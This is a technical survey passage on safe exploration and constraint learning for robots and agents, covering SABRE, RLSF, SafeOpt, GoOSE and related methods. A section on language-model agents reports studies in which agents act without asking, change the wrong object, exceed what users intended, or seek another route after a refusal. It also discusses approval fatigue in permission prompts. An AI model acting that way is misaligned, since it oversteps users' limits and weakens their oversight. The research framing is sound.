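In the line example, the robot starts at position 0.2 and moves in steps of 0.05, and the true threshold is 0.72. The robot must get close to a position to find out whether it is safe, so it has to ask about one step at a time. The answer is "safe" ten times, up to 0.70, and then "forbidden" once. If the robot could ask about any position, it would need at most four questions.

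Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, analyses this restriction for linear boundaries. The paper compares a restricted learner, which can request labels only for randomly sampled points, with a free learner, which can request them for any point it makes up. With enough samples, the restricted learner needs nearly as few labels as the free one, provided that the samples cover every direction from the origin (or its opposite) and that no plane through the origin contains more than a negligible share of them. If either condition fails, the restricted learner can need on the order of $1/\eta$ labels to reach an error of $\eta$, compared with $\log(1/\eta)$ for the free learner. Even when both conditions hold, the number of samples needed can be enormous. In three or more dimensions, for any number of samples fixed in advance, some distribution that meets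 both conditions still forces the restricted learner to use about $1/\eta$ labels.

A robot's experience is likely to violate the first condition, because a robot that stays safe collects no data from large parts of the space. SABRE improves on random sampling by seeking out states where the hypotheses disagree, but it can do this only within the region it has certified as safe.

### Composing test cases: interactive constraint acquisition

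In *constraint programming*, a learner can work without this restriction. A user describes a problem, such as a timetable, by its variables and the constraints on them, and a program called a solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints. Writing the constraints takes expertise, so in *interactive constraint acquisition* the system learns them by asking the user about examples it composes itself.

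The system starts with a list of candidate constraints and an empty list of learned ones. The solver looks for an example that satisfies every learned constraint and breaks at least one candidate. If the user accepts the example, the system deletes every candidate the example breaks. If the user rejects it, the system asks about smaller and smaller parts of the example until it finds the constraint responsible.

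Suppose that three exams, A, B and C, need time slots, and the candidate constraints say that A and B, A and C, or B and C must not coincide. In fact only A and B must not, because they share students. The questions might go as follows:

| Proposed slots | User's answer | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all in slot 1 | No | Looks for the cause |
| A and B in slot 1, C left open | No | Learns that A and B must differ |
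| A and C in slot 1, B in slot 2 | Yes | Deletes the candidate for A and C |
| A in slot 1, B and C in slot 2 | Yes | Deletes the candidate for B and C |

The system stops when no example can satisfy the learned constraints and violate a remaining candidate, because the remaining candidates then already follow from what it has learned. Like CAL, it never asks a question whose answer it could deduce, but it doesn't have to wait for a useful example to turn up.

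In *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023) improve the choice of examples. Their system, GrowAcq, begins with a few variables and adds the others one at a time, which keeps the list of candidates short at each stage. They also choose questions using estimates of how likely each candidate is to be a real constraint. Together, these changes cut the number of questions by up to 60%, and the system still worked with lists of candidates 50 times longer than usual.

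The method works for timetables because the system can fully describe any timetable, and the user can reject a proposed one before anyone sits an exam. A robot would need an equally complete way to describe situations it has not yet seen, and the expert would have to be able to judge them from the description.

Tsouros and colleagues also assume that the user answers every question correctly. They note that interactive methods can't handle wrong labels, though some methods that learn from a fixed set of examples can.

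### If a label is wrong

SABRE has the same weakness. Suppose the true threshold on the line is 0.5 and the expert wrongly labels 0.55 safe. The robot then eliminates every threshold below 0.55, including the true one, and asks only about positions above 0.55. The expert correctly answers "forbidden" every time, so the robot becomes steadily more certain that the threshold is 0.55. No later answer contradicts the mistake, because the robot never asks again about positions between 0.5 and 0.55.

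With an error rate of 1% per label, 70 labels have about an even chance of including at least one mistake. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce that chance to about 2%, if the errors are independent. Repeating questions wouldn't help if the expert has misunderstood the rule and gives the same wrong answer each time.

Active learning has long had more general remedies. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes how disagreement-based algorithms extend to noisy labels and to hypothesis classes that don't contain the truth. These algorithms usually keep every hypothesis that fits the labels almost as well as the best one, so a single contradictory label doesn't eliminate a hypothesis. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) gives an algorithm that tolerates noise but needs only logarithmically many labels when there is no noise and the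 disagreement coefficient is bounded. These algorithms guarantee a low error rate on average, which is weaker than SABRE's guarantee that the robot never takes a forbidden action.

Recent methods for learning constraints handle noise to different degrees. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns from people's preferences between runs and acknowledges that it assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) learns from a single approval or rejection of each whole run. Its model gives every step a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies these numbers to predict the probability that the run has not yet broken the constraint. If three steps get 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, the probability is 0.39, and the model attributes the likely violation mainly to the third step. The method satisfied constraints better than earlier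 methods, including in tests with noisy or inconsistent labels. But it can learn from a rejected run only after the run has happened, so it doesn't prevent violations during learning. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), in which a person only has to stop the robot when a run becomes unsafe, has the same limitation.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) presents an algorithm that combines noisy yes-or-no judgments with a guarantee during training. The algorithm assumes that people are more likely to approve a run the further it is inside the limit, so the share of approvals shows how far inside it is. Under the logistic model common in this field, 73% approval corresponds to a margin of $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$, and 50% approval means that the run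 is exactly at the limit. The margin can therefore be estimated by asking enough people, because their judgments differ.

The algorithm averages these margins over many runs of the current policy and uses an estimate from the low end of the plausible range. It adds the logarithm of the margin to its objective, which pushes the policy away from the limit, ten times as hard at a margin of 0.05 as at 0.5. It also keeps each change to the policy small enough that the policy can't cross the limit even if the estimates are somewhat off. Chen and colleagues prove that with high probability every policy the algorithm runs satisfies the constraint, including the slightly altered ones it tests to see which changes help. In a synthetic test and one with a language model, the algorithm stayed within the limits throughout training. The comparison method crossed them repeatedly but came closer to the best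 possible reward.

This guarantee is for a soft constraint, whereas SABRE rules out every forbidden action. The algorithm behind this guarantee also needs a starting policy that is already safe by some margin, and a correct model of how approval depends on that margin. If all the evaluators overlook the same danger, they will approve confidently and the estimated margin will be too large. The algorithm's greatest drawback is the number of judgments it may need. The bound on that number grows as $1/\eta^8$, so reducing the target error tenfold multiplies the bound by 100 million.

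## Expert queries for neural networks and language-model agents

SABRE asks the expert only about actions in the region of disagreement, which nobody can compute exactly for neural networks. A learner that represents the constraint as a neural network can instead train several networks and ask the expert about cases where they disagree, a version of query by committee, or it can ask about situations unlike any the expert has already labelled.

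### Disagreement in an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that differ because they start from different random weights or learn from different samples of the data. For a given action, network $k$ outputs a probability $p_k$ that the action is forbidden, and votes "forbidden" if $p_k$ is above one half. If $v$ is the share of networks that vote this way, *vote disagreement* is the entropy

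$$h(v), \qquad \text{where}\quad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 1 bit when it splits evenly.

*Mutual information* also takes account of how confident each network is. For $K$ networks with average probability $\bar p$, it is

$$I = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k).$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the ensemble as a whole, and the second is the average uncertainty of its individual members. The difference is how much the expert's label would reveal, on average, about which network is right. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) uses the name Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) for the rule of querying where this difference is largest.

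Here is how the two measures compare for four networks that judge a car's actions:

| Situation | Probabilities of "forbidden" | Vote disagreement (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through an amber light, on which careful drivers differ | 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| A type of junction absent from the data | 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 1 | 0.92 |
| A type of junction with few examples | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 | 0 | 0.09 |

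The votes split on the amber light because it is ambiguous in itself, so more labels would also split about evenly and the networks would learn almost nothing from them. At the unfamiliar junction, one label would show which networks are wrong. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which uses BALD to choose galaxy images for labelling, describes this useful case as confident disagreement between possible models. In the third row, mutual information captures a difference that a vote count does not.

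An action with low mutual information can still be unsafe, because low mutual information means only that the learner would gain little information from a label. A cautious agent therefore still has to stop or ask each time it reaches the amber light.

### When every network makes the same mistake

*Activized Learning* points out that if a learner keeps every hypothesis consistent with the data (an exact version space), and the true one is among them, a unanimous verdict must be right. But an ensemble is only a small sample of the networks that fit the data. If 10% of those networks would classify an action as forbidden, five drawn at random will all classify it as permitted 59% of the time, and the learner then won't query the expert. The real risk is higher because networks that share an architecture and a dataset probably make the same mistakes. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of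 SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) accordingly describes disagreement as a proxy for the uncertainty that more data would remove.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* shows how many mistakes a confidence trigger can miss. In one test, a language model sorted software tools by what they can do, such as deleting files or spending money. When the researcher simulated a ban on each category, the model let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Classifying the same tool ten times, a simple form of ensemble, gave inconsistent action labels for five of ten deliberately difficult tools. Repetition exposed some unstable tools that had passed the confidence threshold, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model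 makes every time.

One remedy is to have the expert check a random sample of the cases where the networks agree. If 2% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, checking 100 of them finds at least one mistake about 87% of the time. Another remedy is to trigger queries based only on whether the situation is new, regardless of the networks' verdicts.

### Judging whole runs: the RLSF algorithm

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) takes the second approach. Its algorithm, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), assumes the reward and budget are known and learns which state-action pairs have a cost of 1 instead of 0. After each round of practice, RLSF divides selected runs into segments, which may be as long as the whole run. An evaluator, either a person or a program, labels a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state.

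The difficulty is to work out which state was to blame. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is safe, the segment is safe with probability $\prod_t p_t$. Over 1,000 steps this product collapses towards zero. Even with every $p_t$ at 0.99 it is only 0.00004, and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore replace the probability of an unsafe segment, $1-\prod_t p_t$, with $\prod_t (1-p_t)$. The quantity to minimise becomes

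$$L = -\sum_{\text{safe segments}}\ \sum_t \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{\text{unsafe segments}}\ \sum_t \log(1-p_t),$$

which amounts to giving every state the label of its segment and training an ordinary classifier. For a state-action pair that appears $G$ times in safe segments and $B$ times in unsafe ones, the best possible classifier outputs $p = G/(G+B)$. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 wherever $p$ is below one half.

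Suppose a robot passes through a harmless doorway in 30 safe segments and in 50 segments that become unsafe later. The doorway gets $p = 30/80 = 0.375$, so RLSF wrongly marks it as forbidden. With a perfect evaluator and an ideal classifier, RLSF never marks a forbidden state as safe, because such a state never appears in a safe segment. A policy that stays within budget under the inferred cost therefore also stays within budget under the true cost. This guarantee requires labels for every state, and a trained network only approximates the ideal classifier.

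RLSF shows the evaluator a run only if it contains at least a set number of new states. It multiplies each state vector by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the result, a technique called SimHash. A state is new if no labelled state has the same pattern of signs. The paper's text describes this test correctly, but its pseudocode reverses it and would never show the evaluator a first run. A state with every entry twice that of a labelled state has the same signs, so it doesn't count as new even though it is more extreme.

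### What the feedback cost and achieved

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated robot tasks and three driving scenarios, using a script with access to the true cost as the evaluator. The table compares RLSF's average over six runs with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that was given the true cost. It reports violations as a percentage of steps for the first three tasks and as a total cost for the last two.

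| Task | Labels | Reward, RLSF | Reward, cost known | Violations, RLSF | Violations, cost known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle between two boundaries | 890 | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Swim without passing a line | 647 | 16.1 | 22.6 | 0.01% | 3.91% |
| Walk under a speed limit | 4,170 | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 7.9 million | 24.7 | 26.2 | 35.1 (limit 40) | 34.2 |
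| Push a box with a car | 3.4 million | 1.5 | 3.1 | 27.7 (limit 35) | 20.5 |

The jump in the number of labels comes from using shorter segments. In seven of the 14 tasks, one label covered a whole run of 500 or 1,000 steps. In the other seven, the evaluator had to label every step, either because contact with an obstacle was too brief to locate from a label on the whole run, or because early driving was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe. Chirra and colleagues count queries in runs, but their 7,892 runs contain 7.9 million steps. At one label per second, a person would need 91 days without a break to label them all.

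The learned costs also transferred between robots when Chirra and colleagues left out features of the robot's own body. On the circle task, they used a cost function learned with a simple robot to train a harder one. The second robot earned a reward of 2.0, compared with 2.7 when trained on the true cost, and had fewer violations.

Choosing runs by novelty also led to better policies than choosing them at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, with about 2,000 queries for each method. This suggests that a network's uncertainty is a poor basis for choosing queries, but the comparison used only three random seeds and didn't include an ensemble, which Chirra and colleagues considered too computationally demanding to train.

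RLSF has no good way to relax excessive caution. If it underestimates the cost of a state, the agent enters that state, commits a violation and receives a correction. When the cost is overestimated, however, as with the doorway, the agent stays away and never collects the safe runs that would lower the estimate. The novelty rule doesn't help, because a doorway that appears in labelled runs is no longer new. Chirra and colleagues tried raising the cost limit, which increased the reward in a task where RLSF was too cautious. But nobody knows the right increase in advance, and raising the limit too far removes the safety guarantee.

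Later methods relax other requirements. TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues described earlier, doesn't need to be given the budget, and can learn from labels on the first part of a run as well as on whole runs. In its 12 test tasks the labels again came from the true cost, so neither study tested human judgement. *SafeMIL* (2025) and *OSIL* (2026) use no queries, and instead learn costs from a fixed set of runs that someone has marked as undesirable and a larger unmarked set. OSIL trains its cost model to give the undesirable runs higher totals. SafeMIL compares groups of partial runs, so that a few harmless stretches inside bad runs average out. Learning from fixed data saves the evaluator's time, but the learner can't query the evaluator about cases the data leave ambiguous.

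### Language-model agents that guess

A language-model agent receives instructions in ordinary language and acts through software tools. It has no explicit set of hypotheses about what its user permits. It can ask the user a question at any point, but often doesn't.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, first with full instructions and then with the goal, the context or the constraints made ambiguous or left out. Its 20,160 runs combined five models with four *harnesses*, the programs that supply a model with context and run its tool calls. Agents obeyed the constraints in 98.7% of runs with full instructions, 46.6% when the constraints were ambiguous and 4.7% when they were missing, although they completed about as many tasks in each case.

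The last figure needs careful interpretation, since an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has mentioned. With ambiguous constraints, however, the instructions contained a hint of a limit, and the agents still seldom asked. Huang and colleagues estimate that if users had fully answered every question the agents asked, compliance would have risen only to 50.8% and 9.4%. The harness strongly affected how often agents asked. Averaged over all kinds of missing or ambiguous information, they asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

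Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found similar behaviour in tasks such as deleting old branches of a code repository or restarting a server. They wrote 2,208 instructions that varied in how clearly they stated the action, its target and its possible consequences. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than the user intended. They were barely less likely to act when the instruction placed the task on a shared or live system. These agents behave as if anything not clearly forbidden were permitted, which is the opposite of the conservative policy.

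Models differ in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions with incomplete instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question about halfway through, when an agent may already have acted on a guess.

Training can change this. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to seek clarification. The agent asked for it on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear ones. The second measure matters because an agent could score well on the first by asking about everything. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark that includes actions needing the user's confirmation, doesn't penalise extra questions because many of them are reasonable. An agent tuned to such a score could ask more often than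 a person is willing to answer carefully.

### How carefully people answer

Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

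The decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. Software practitioners reported similar habits in a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, though, with 20.6% saying they approve requests by default and 33.6% saying they had become less careful over time.

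Such answers are poor training data. If reviewers approve 86.4% of dangerous commands, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by at most $1/0.864 \approx 1.16$, even if they approve every safe command. Once reviewers have handled 50 requests, the factor is at most about 1.05. A refusal is much more informative, multiplying the odds of danger by about 4.5 if people refuse about 3% of safe commands. An algorithm such as SABRE, which permanently eliminates hypotheses after one "safe" label, would quickly learn the wrong constraint from these reviewers.

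Asking less often may not be enough to fix this. In the permission-policy study, one group reviewed all 18 actions in a simulated day, and another reviewed only the 10 that a model had flagged. Both groups saw the same seven actions that went beyond the user's request. The first group approved 40% of them and the second 46%, so fewer requests didn't make people noticeably stricter. However, 18 requests may be too few for fatigue to matter.

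People also need to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Users could judge the request if it showed which files would change. Asking users to approve plans may also help, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests to run commands.

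Anthropic's own remedy is a classifier that reviews each command in the user's place. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test, and its performance didn't decline over a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Turning approvals into lasting rules

The simplest way to learn from an approval is to let the user make it permanent. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A user who is tired of approving one harmless script can therefore end up approving actions that nobody has considered.

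People tend to avoid committing themselves when they have to set rules in advance. In the permission-policy study, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When these rules later required their approval for actions beyond the original request, they approved two thirds of those actions.

A model can instead try to predict the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on requests to share personal data. They collected 7,563 decisions from 181 people and gave a language model each person's earlier decisions, along with predictions based on people who had decided similarly. The model predicted 85.1% of new decisions correctly. Without any history, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting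 "allow" (69.3%). With decisions from one to four earlier tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

The model's errors matter more than its average accuracy, because it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user would have refused. When limited to its most confident predictions, it was 94.4% accurate but could decide only 25.9% of requests, leaving the rest to the user. Wu and colleagues also found that the language model tended to follow the predictions from similar people even when those predictions were wrong, so agreement between the two was no evidence that either was right.

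Hedwig (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a coding agent that updates its behaviour each time the developer approves or refuses an action. A small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change and how often the developer has refused similar actions. Depending on the score, Hedwig acts silently, acts and mentions it afterwards, or asks first. The program enforces rules that the developer states outright, such as never writing to a certain folder, whatever the score.

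The evaluation was very small and used invented developers. For a cautious developer, Hedwig asked before all four of the changes that needed approval and before two that didn't. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in an instruction file, asked before only two of the four. For a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

Real approvals would be harder to learn from. In this test, Hedwig inferred that a developer wanted fewer questions once the approval rate reached 90%, and the average Claude Code user's rate is already 97%. Hedwig would treat a developer who approves everything out of fatigue like one who has checked the agent's work and trusts it. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* advises against reading repeated approvals as stable preferences. It also recommends letting users say whether a refusal applies to one action or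 to the whole approach, because the agent may otherwise look for another way to do what the user refused.

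## Expanding a known safe region from measurements

Some constraints differ from those inferred from people mainly because a robot can measure the safety value directly with a sensor, such as the slope of the ground or the angle of a tipping bottle. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a measurement shows how much margin remains. If the value can't change too fast from one place to the next, the robot can also use that margin to certify nearby places it hasn't visited as safe.

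A sensor detects only what it was built to measure (a slope sensor won't detect a flower bed), so a person still has to choose the hazard and set its limit. The robot then works out where in its environment the hazard stays within that limit.

### From one reading to the next

Suppose that a hazard level must stay at or below 1 and changes by at most 0.2 per metre. A robot reads 0.4 where it stands. The hazard would have to rise by 0.6 to reach the limit, which takes at least $0.6/0.2 = 3$ metres, so everything within 3 metres is safe. The robot drives 3 metres ahead and reads 0.7, which certifies another $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$ metres. In general, a reading $q(z)$ at position $z$ certifies every position $x$ for which

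$$q(z) + L\,d(z,x) \le 1,$$

where $d$ is the distance and $L$, the *Lipschitz constant*, is the fastest possible rate of change.

These two readings fit a hazard that rises steadily by 0.1 per metre and reaches the limit at 6 metres. Each new reading then halves the remaining distance, and after seven readings the robot has certified all but the last 5 centimetres. If the assumed maximum rate $L$ were 1 per metre, the robot would need about 46 readings to get equally close. If $L$ were 0.05 per metre, the first reading would certify 12 metres, twice the true safe distance.

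Sensor noise reduces the margin. If a reading can be wrong by 0.1, a reading of 0.4 certifies only 2.5 metres. Averaging repeated readings reduces random errors but never removes them. A robot that measures the hazard to within 0.05 must give up the last half metre, because at 5.5 metres the hazard is 0.95 and the possible error takes up the remaining margin.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm built on this kind of expansion. SafeOpt looks for the highest-scoring option while testing only options it has certified as scoring above a threshold. A Gaussian process gives each option's score a confidence interval, and SafeOpt uses the lower end of that interval to certify similar options. Among the certified options that could be the best or could help certify new ones, it tests the one with the widest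 interval. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe option and comes close to the best option that any safe algorithm could reach from the same start.

SafeOpt was tested on film ratings and on records of spinal stimulation in injured rats. For a viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* 5 out of 5, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the safety threshold, the average of all ratings. An algorithm without the safety rule recommended *So I Married an Axe Murderer* fourth, and that film scored below the threshold.

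### Intervals in the proof and in practice

The intervals in SafeOpt's proof extend $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the estimate, with

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta).$$

Here $B$ limits how irregular the unknown function can be, $\gamma_t$ is the most information $t$ measurements could give about it, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. With $\gamma_t = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the interval extends at least 90 standard deviations at the first measurement, so wide that it would certify almost nothing.

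Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that all earlier implementations they know of use a constant instead, usually two standard deviations, and so lose the guarantee. Newer formulas give rigorous intervals only slightly wider than those from the usual constants. But these formulas still need a value for $B$, which nobody can currently derive from ordinary engineering knowledge, and a wrong value led to significant violations in the paper's experiments.

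*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) introduces LoSBO, an algorithm that certifies options as in the worked example, using only a known maximum rate of change and a known maximum sensor error. The Gaussian process only helps choose what to measure, so errors in it can waste measurements but can't cause violations. The paper also reports that LoSBO outperformed existing methods on several classes of function. An engineer can often derive a maximum rate of change from physics or a detailed simulation, but the guarantee fails if that value is too low.

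### Getting back

SafeOpt can test any certified option at any time, whereas a robot has to travel to a place to measure it. Suppose the robot can drop off a ledge 2 metres ahead but can't climb back up. The hazard at the bottom is 0.5, which is within the limit, but the robot could be trapped there.

SafeMDP (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*) therefore sets three conditions for each new state. The state must be within the limit, the robot must be able to reach it through certified states, and the robot must be able to return through certified states to the region it already knew. If the robot later certifies a ramp from the bottom of the ledge back to the top, it may drop down.

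Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre terrain model of Mars, with a hill too steep for the rover to climb and a crater it could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return condition soon reached a place from which it had no safe move, and a version without the safety condition drove over the crater's edge. The experiment used a constant $\beta_t = 2$, so the proof doesn't cover it.

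### Pessimistic and optimistic safe sets

SafeMDP tries to learn the whole region it can safely reach, even if its task needs only one corner. Three years later, the same researchers presented GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), which expands the region only towards places the task needs. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, describe how it keeps track of two sets:

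- The **pessimistic safe set** contains every place that the robot can certify if the hazard is as high as the evidence allows. The robot may go only to these places.
- The **optimistic safe set** contains every place that the robot could still certify if the hazard turned out to be as low as the evidence allows. These are the only destinations worth considering.

Let $l(z)$ and $u(z)$ be the lowest and highest plausible hazard at $z$. A place $x$ joins the pessimistic set if some $z$ already in it satisfies the first condition below, and joins the optimistic set if some $z$ in that set satisfies the second:

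$$u(z) + L\,d(z,x) \le 1, \qquad\qquad l(z) + L\,d(z,x) + \varepsilon \le 1 .$$

The robot aims to measure only to within $\varepsilon$. Starting from the known safe region, it applies each rule repeatedly and removes places that it couldn't both reach and return from.

In the worked example, the first reading puts everything up to 3 metres in the pessimistic set. The optimistic set extends much further because the hazard might fall beyond that point. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, accurate readings near the edge eventually cut the optimistic set back to 5.5 metres. The last half metre is permitted, but the robot excludes it because no measurement of the required accuracy could certify it. A place outside the optimistic set may therefore still be permitted.

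### GoOSE

GoOSE works with an ordinary algorithm that knows nothing about safety and simply proposes a destination from the optimistic set. It then goes through these steps:

1. If the destination is in the pessimistic set, let the robot go there.
2. Otherwise, rank the places that are in the optimistic set but not yet certified. One option is to rank them by the cost of the path from each place to the destination.
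3. Take the highest-ranked place that a favourable reading somewhere in the pessimistic set could certify. Among the positions where such a reading is possible, measure the one with the widest interval.
4. Update both sets. Repeat until the destination joins the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one, in which case the ordinary algorithm proposes another.

When one measurement certifies a series of places as safe, each inferred from the one before, GoOSE adds them all to the safe region at once, while SafeMDP adds one place per iteration.

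Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE stays safe with high probability whatever ranking it uses. In the worst case it needs as many measurements as learning the whole region, because the destination may be at the far end. Any saving therefore has to be shown by experiment. They ran 64 simulated journeys at 16 sites on Mars, on square maps 100 to 150 tiles wide, with each tile representing 10 metres. The table gives results as a percentage of SafeMDP's. SEO is an earlier goal-directed method that isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

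| Relative to SafeMDP | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before finding a first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

On 800 artificial maps, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP. SEO's routes were much shorter on Mars because it plans for short routes, whereas GoOSE is designed to save measurements. SEO might therefore be better for a rover that drives slowly but measures quickly. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could also account for the robot's distance from each place.

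These experiments used a constant interval of three standard deviations. They also certified places as safe directly from the Gaussian process, because the maximum rate of change is hard to know in practice. The tested version therefore lacks the proven guarantee, as was the case with SafeMDP.

### When the robot may slip

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that every move goes as planned, but a rover on sand may slide sideways into a square it hasn't certified. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) adapts GoOSE to moves with random outcomes by changing the conditions for arrival and return.

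A move is safe only if every possible outcome is acceptable. In the grid experiment, a robot that tries to move up succeeds with probability 0.35 and otherwise ends up diagonally to the left or right of its starting square. It can try this move only if all three squares are within the limit and allow a safe return. The robot therefore won't enter a passage one square wide with forbidden squares on both sides.

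The robot may slip off any fixed path back, so a safe return requires a set of certified states. In each of these states, the robot must have an action that is certain to keep it inside the set and has some chance of bringing it closer to the old region. If the set has finitely many states, the robot eventually gets back with probability 1. For example, if each attempt to return has a 35% chance of success and every failure leaves the robot somewhere it can try again, it gets back within ten attempts 98.7% of the time.

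The baseline in the experiments was GoOSE, modified to check whether its intended next state was safe and replan if it wasn't. In the first two tests, a ground robot had to reach a goal among hazards on eight maps.

| Test | Runs per method | Method | Reached the goal safely | Broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80 | Baseline | 35% | 65% |
| | | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
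| Continuous space | 425 | Baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Continuous space, less cautious when stuck | 425 | Baseline | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| | | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Pushing past objects | 55 | Baseline | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| | | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 81.8% | 3.6% |

The grid experiment had no violations in 80 runs, which is still compatible with a true violation rate of almost 4%. The algorithm was also given the exact probability of each slip, which a real rover would have to estimate.

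In continuous space, the method drops the return condition, so the robot can get stuck. About 23% of runs stalled, neither reaching the goal nor breaking the constraint. Shinde and colleagues let the robot narrow its confidence intervals by 1% each time it found nothing new to explore, down to a fixed minimum. This cut stalled runs to under 2% but raised violations from 6.8% to 9.9%. They attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

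In the last test, a simulated robot arm had to push past bottles that looked the same but differed in mass and balance, without tipping any of them more than 18 degrees. The arm gently pushed each bottle to learn how far it tipped. It succeeded in 45 of 55 runs, with two violations. A version that assumed slightly more randomness had no violations but succeeded in 42 runs (76.4%). Shinde and colleagues also had a real arm push past crisp tubes weighted with rocks and foam. It succeeded in both arrangements they report, though they compared it only with an arm that went straight for the goal.

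### How accurate a constraint has to be

None of these methods deliberately crosses the limit to locate it. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) consider a learner that is allowed to fail a few times, and ask which parts of the constraint it must learn correctly.

Massiani and colleagues assume that the system already has a preferred policy and that a controller replaces each preferred action with the nearest one the learned constraint permits. Suppose that in some state the policy prefers an action of 0.6, but only actions from 0.2 to 0.5 avoid eventual failure. The best safe action is then 0.5. For the controller to choose it, the learned constraint must permit 0.5 and forbid the unsafe actions at least as close to 0.6, which are those above 0.5 and up to 0.7. They call these unsafe actions the *critical set*. The constraint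 can wrongly forbid 0.3 or wrongly permit 0.8 without changing the controller's action. They prove that a constraint that permits the best safe actions leads to the best safe policy if and only if it excludes the whole critical set.

The controller encounters these errors without any special exploration. If the learned constraint permits an action in the critical set, the controller selects it over the best safe action and fails, and the learner then corrects the constraint.

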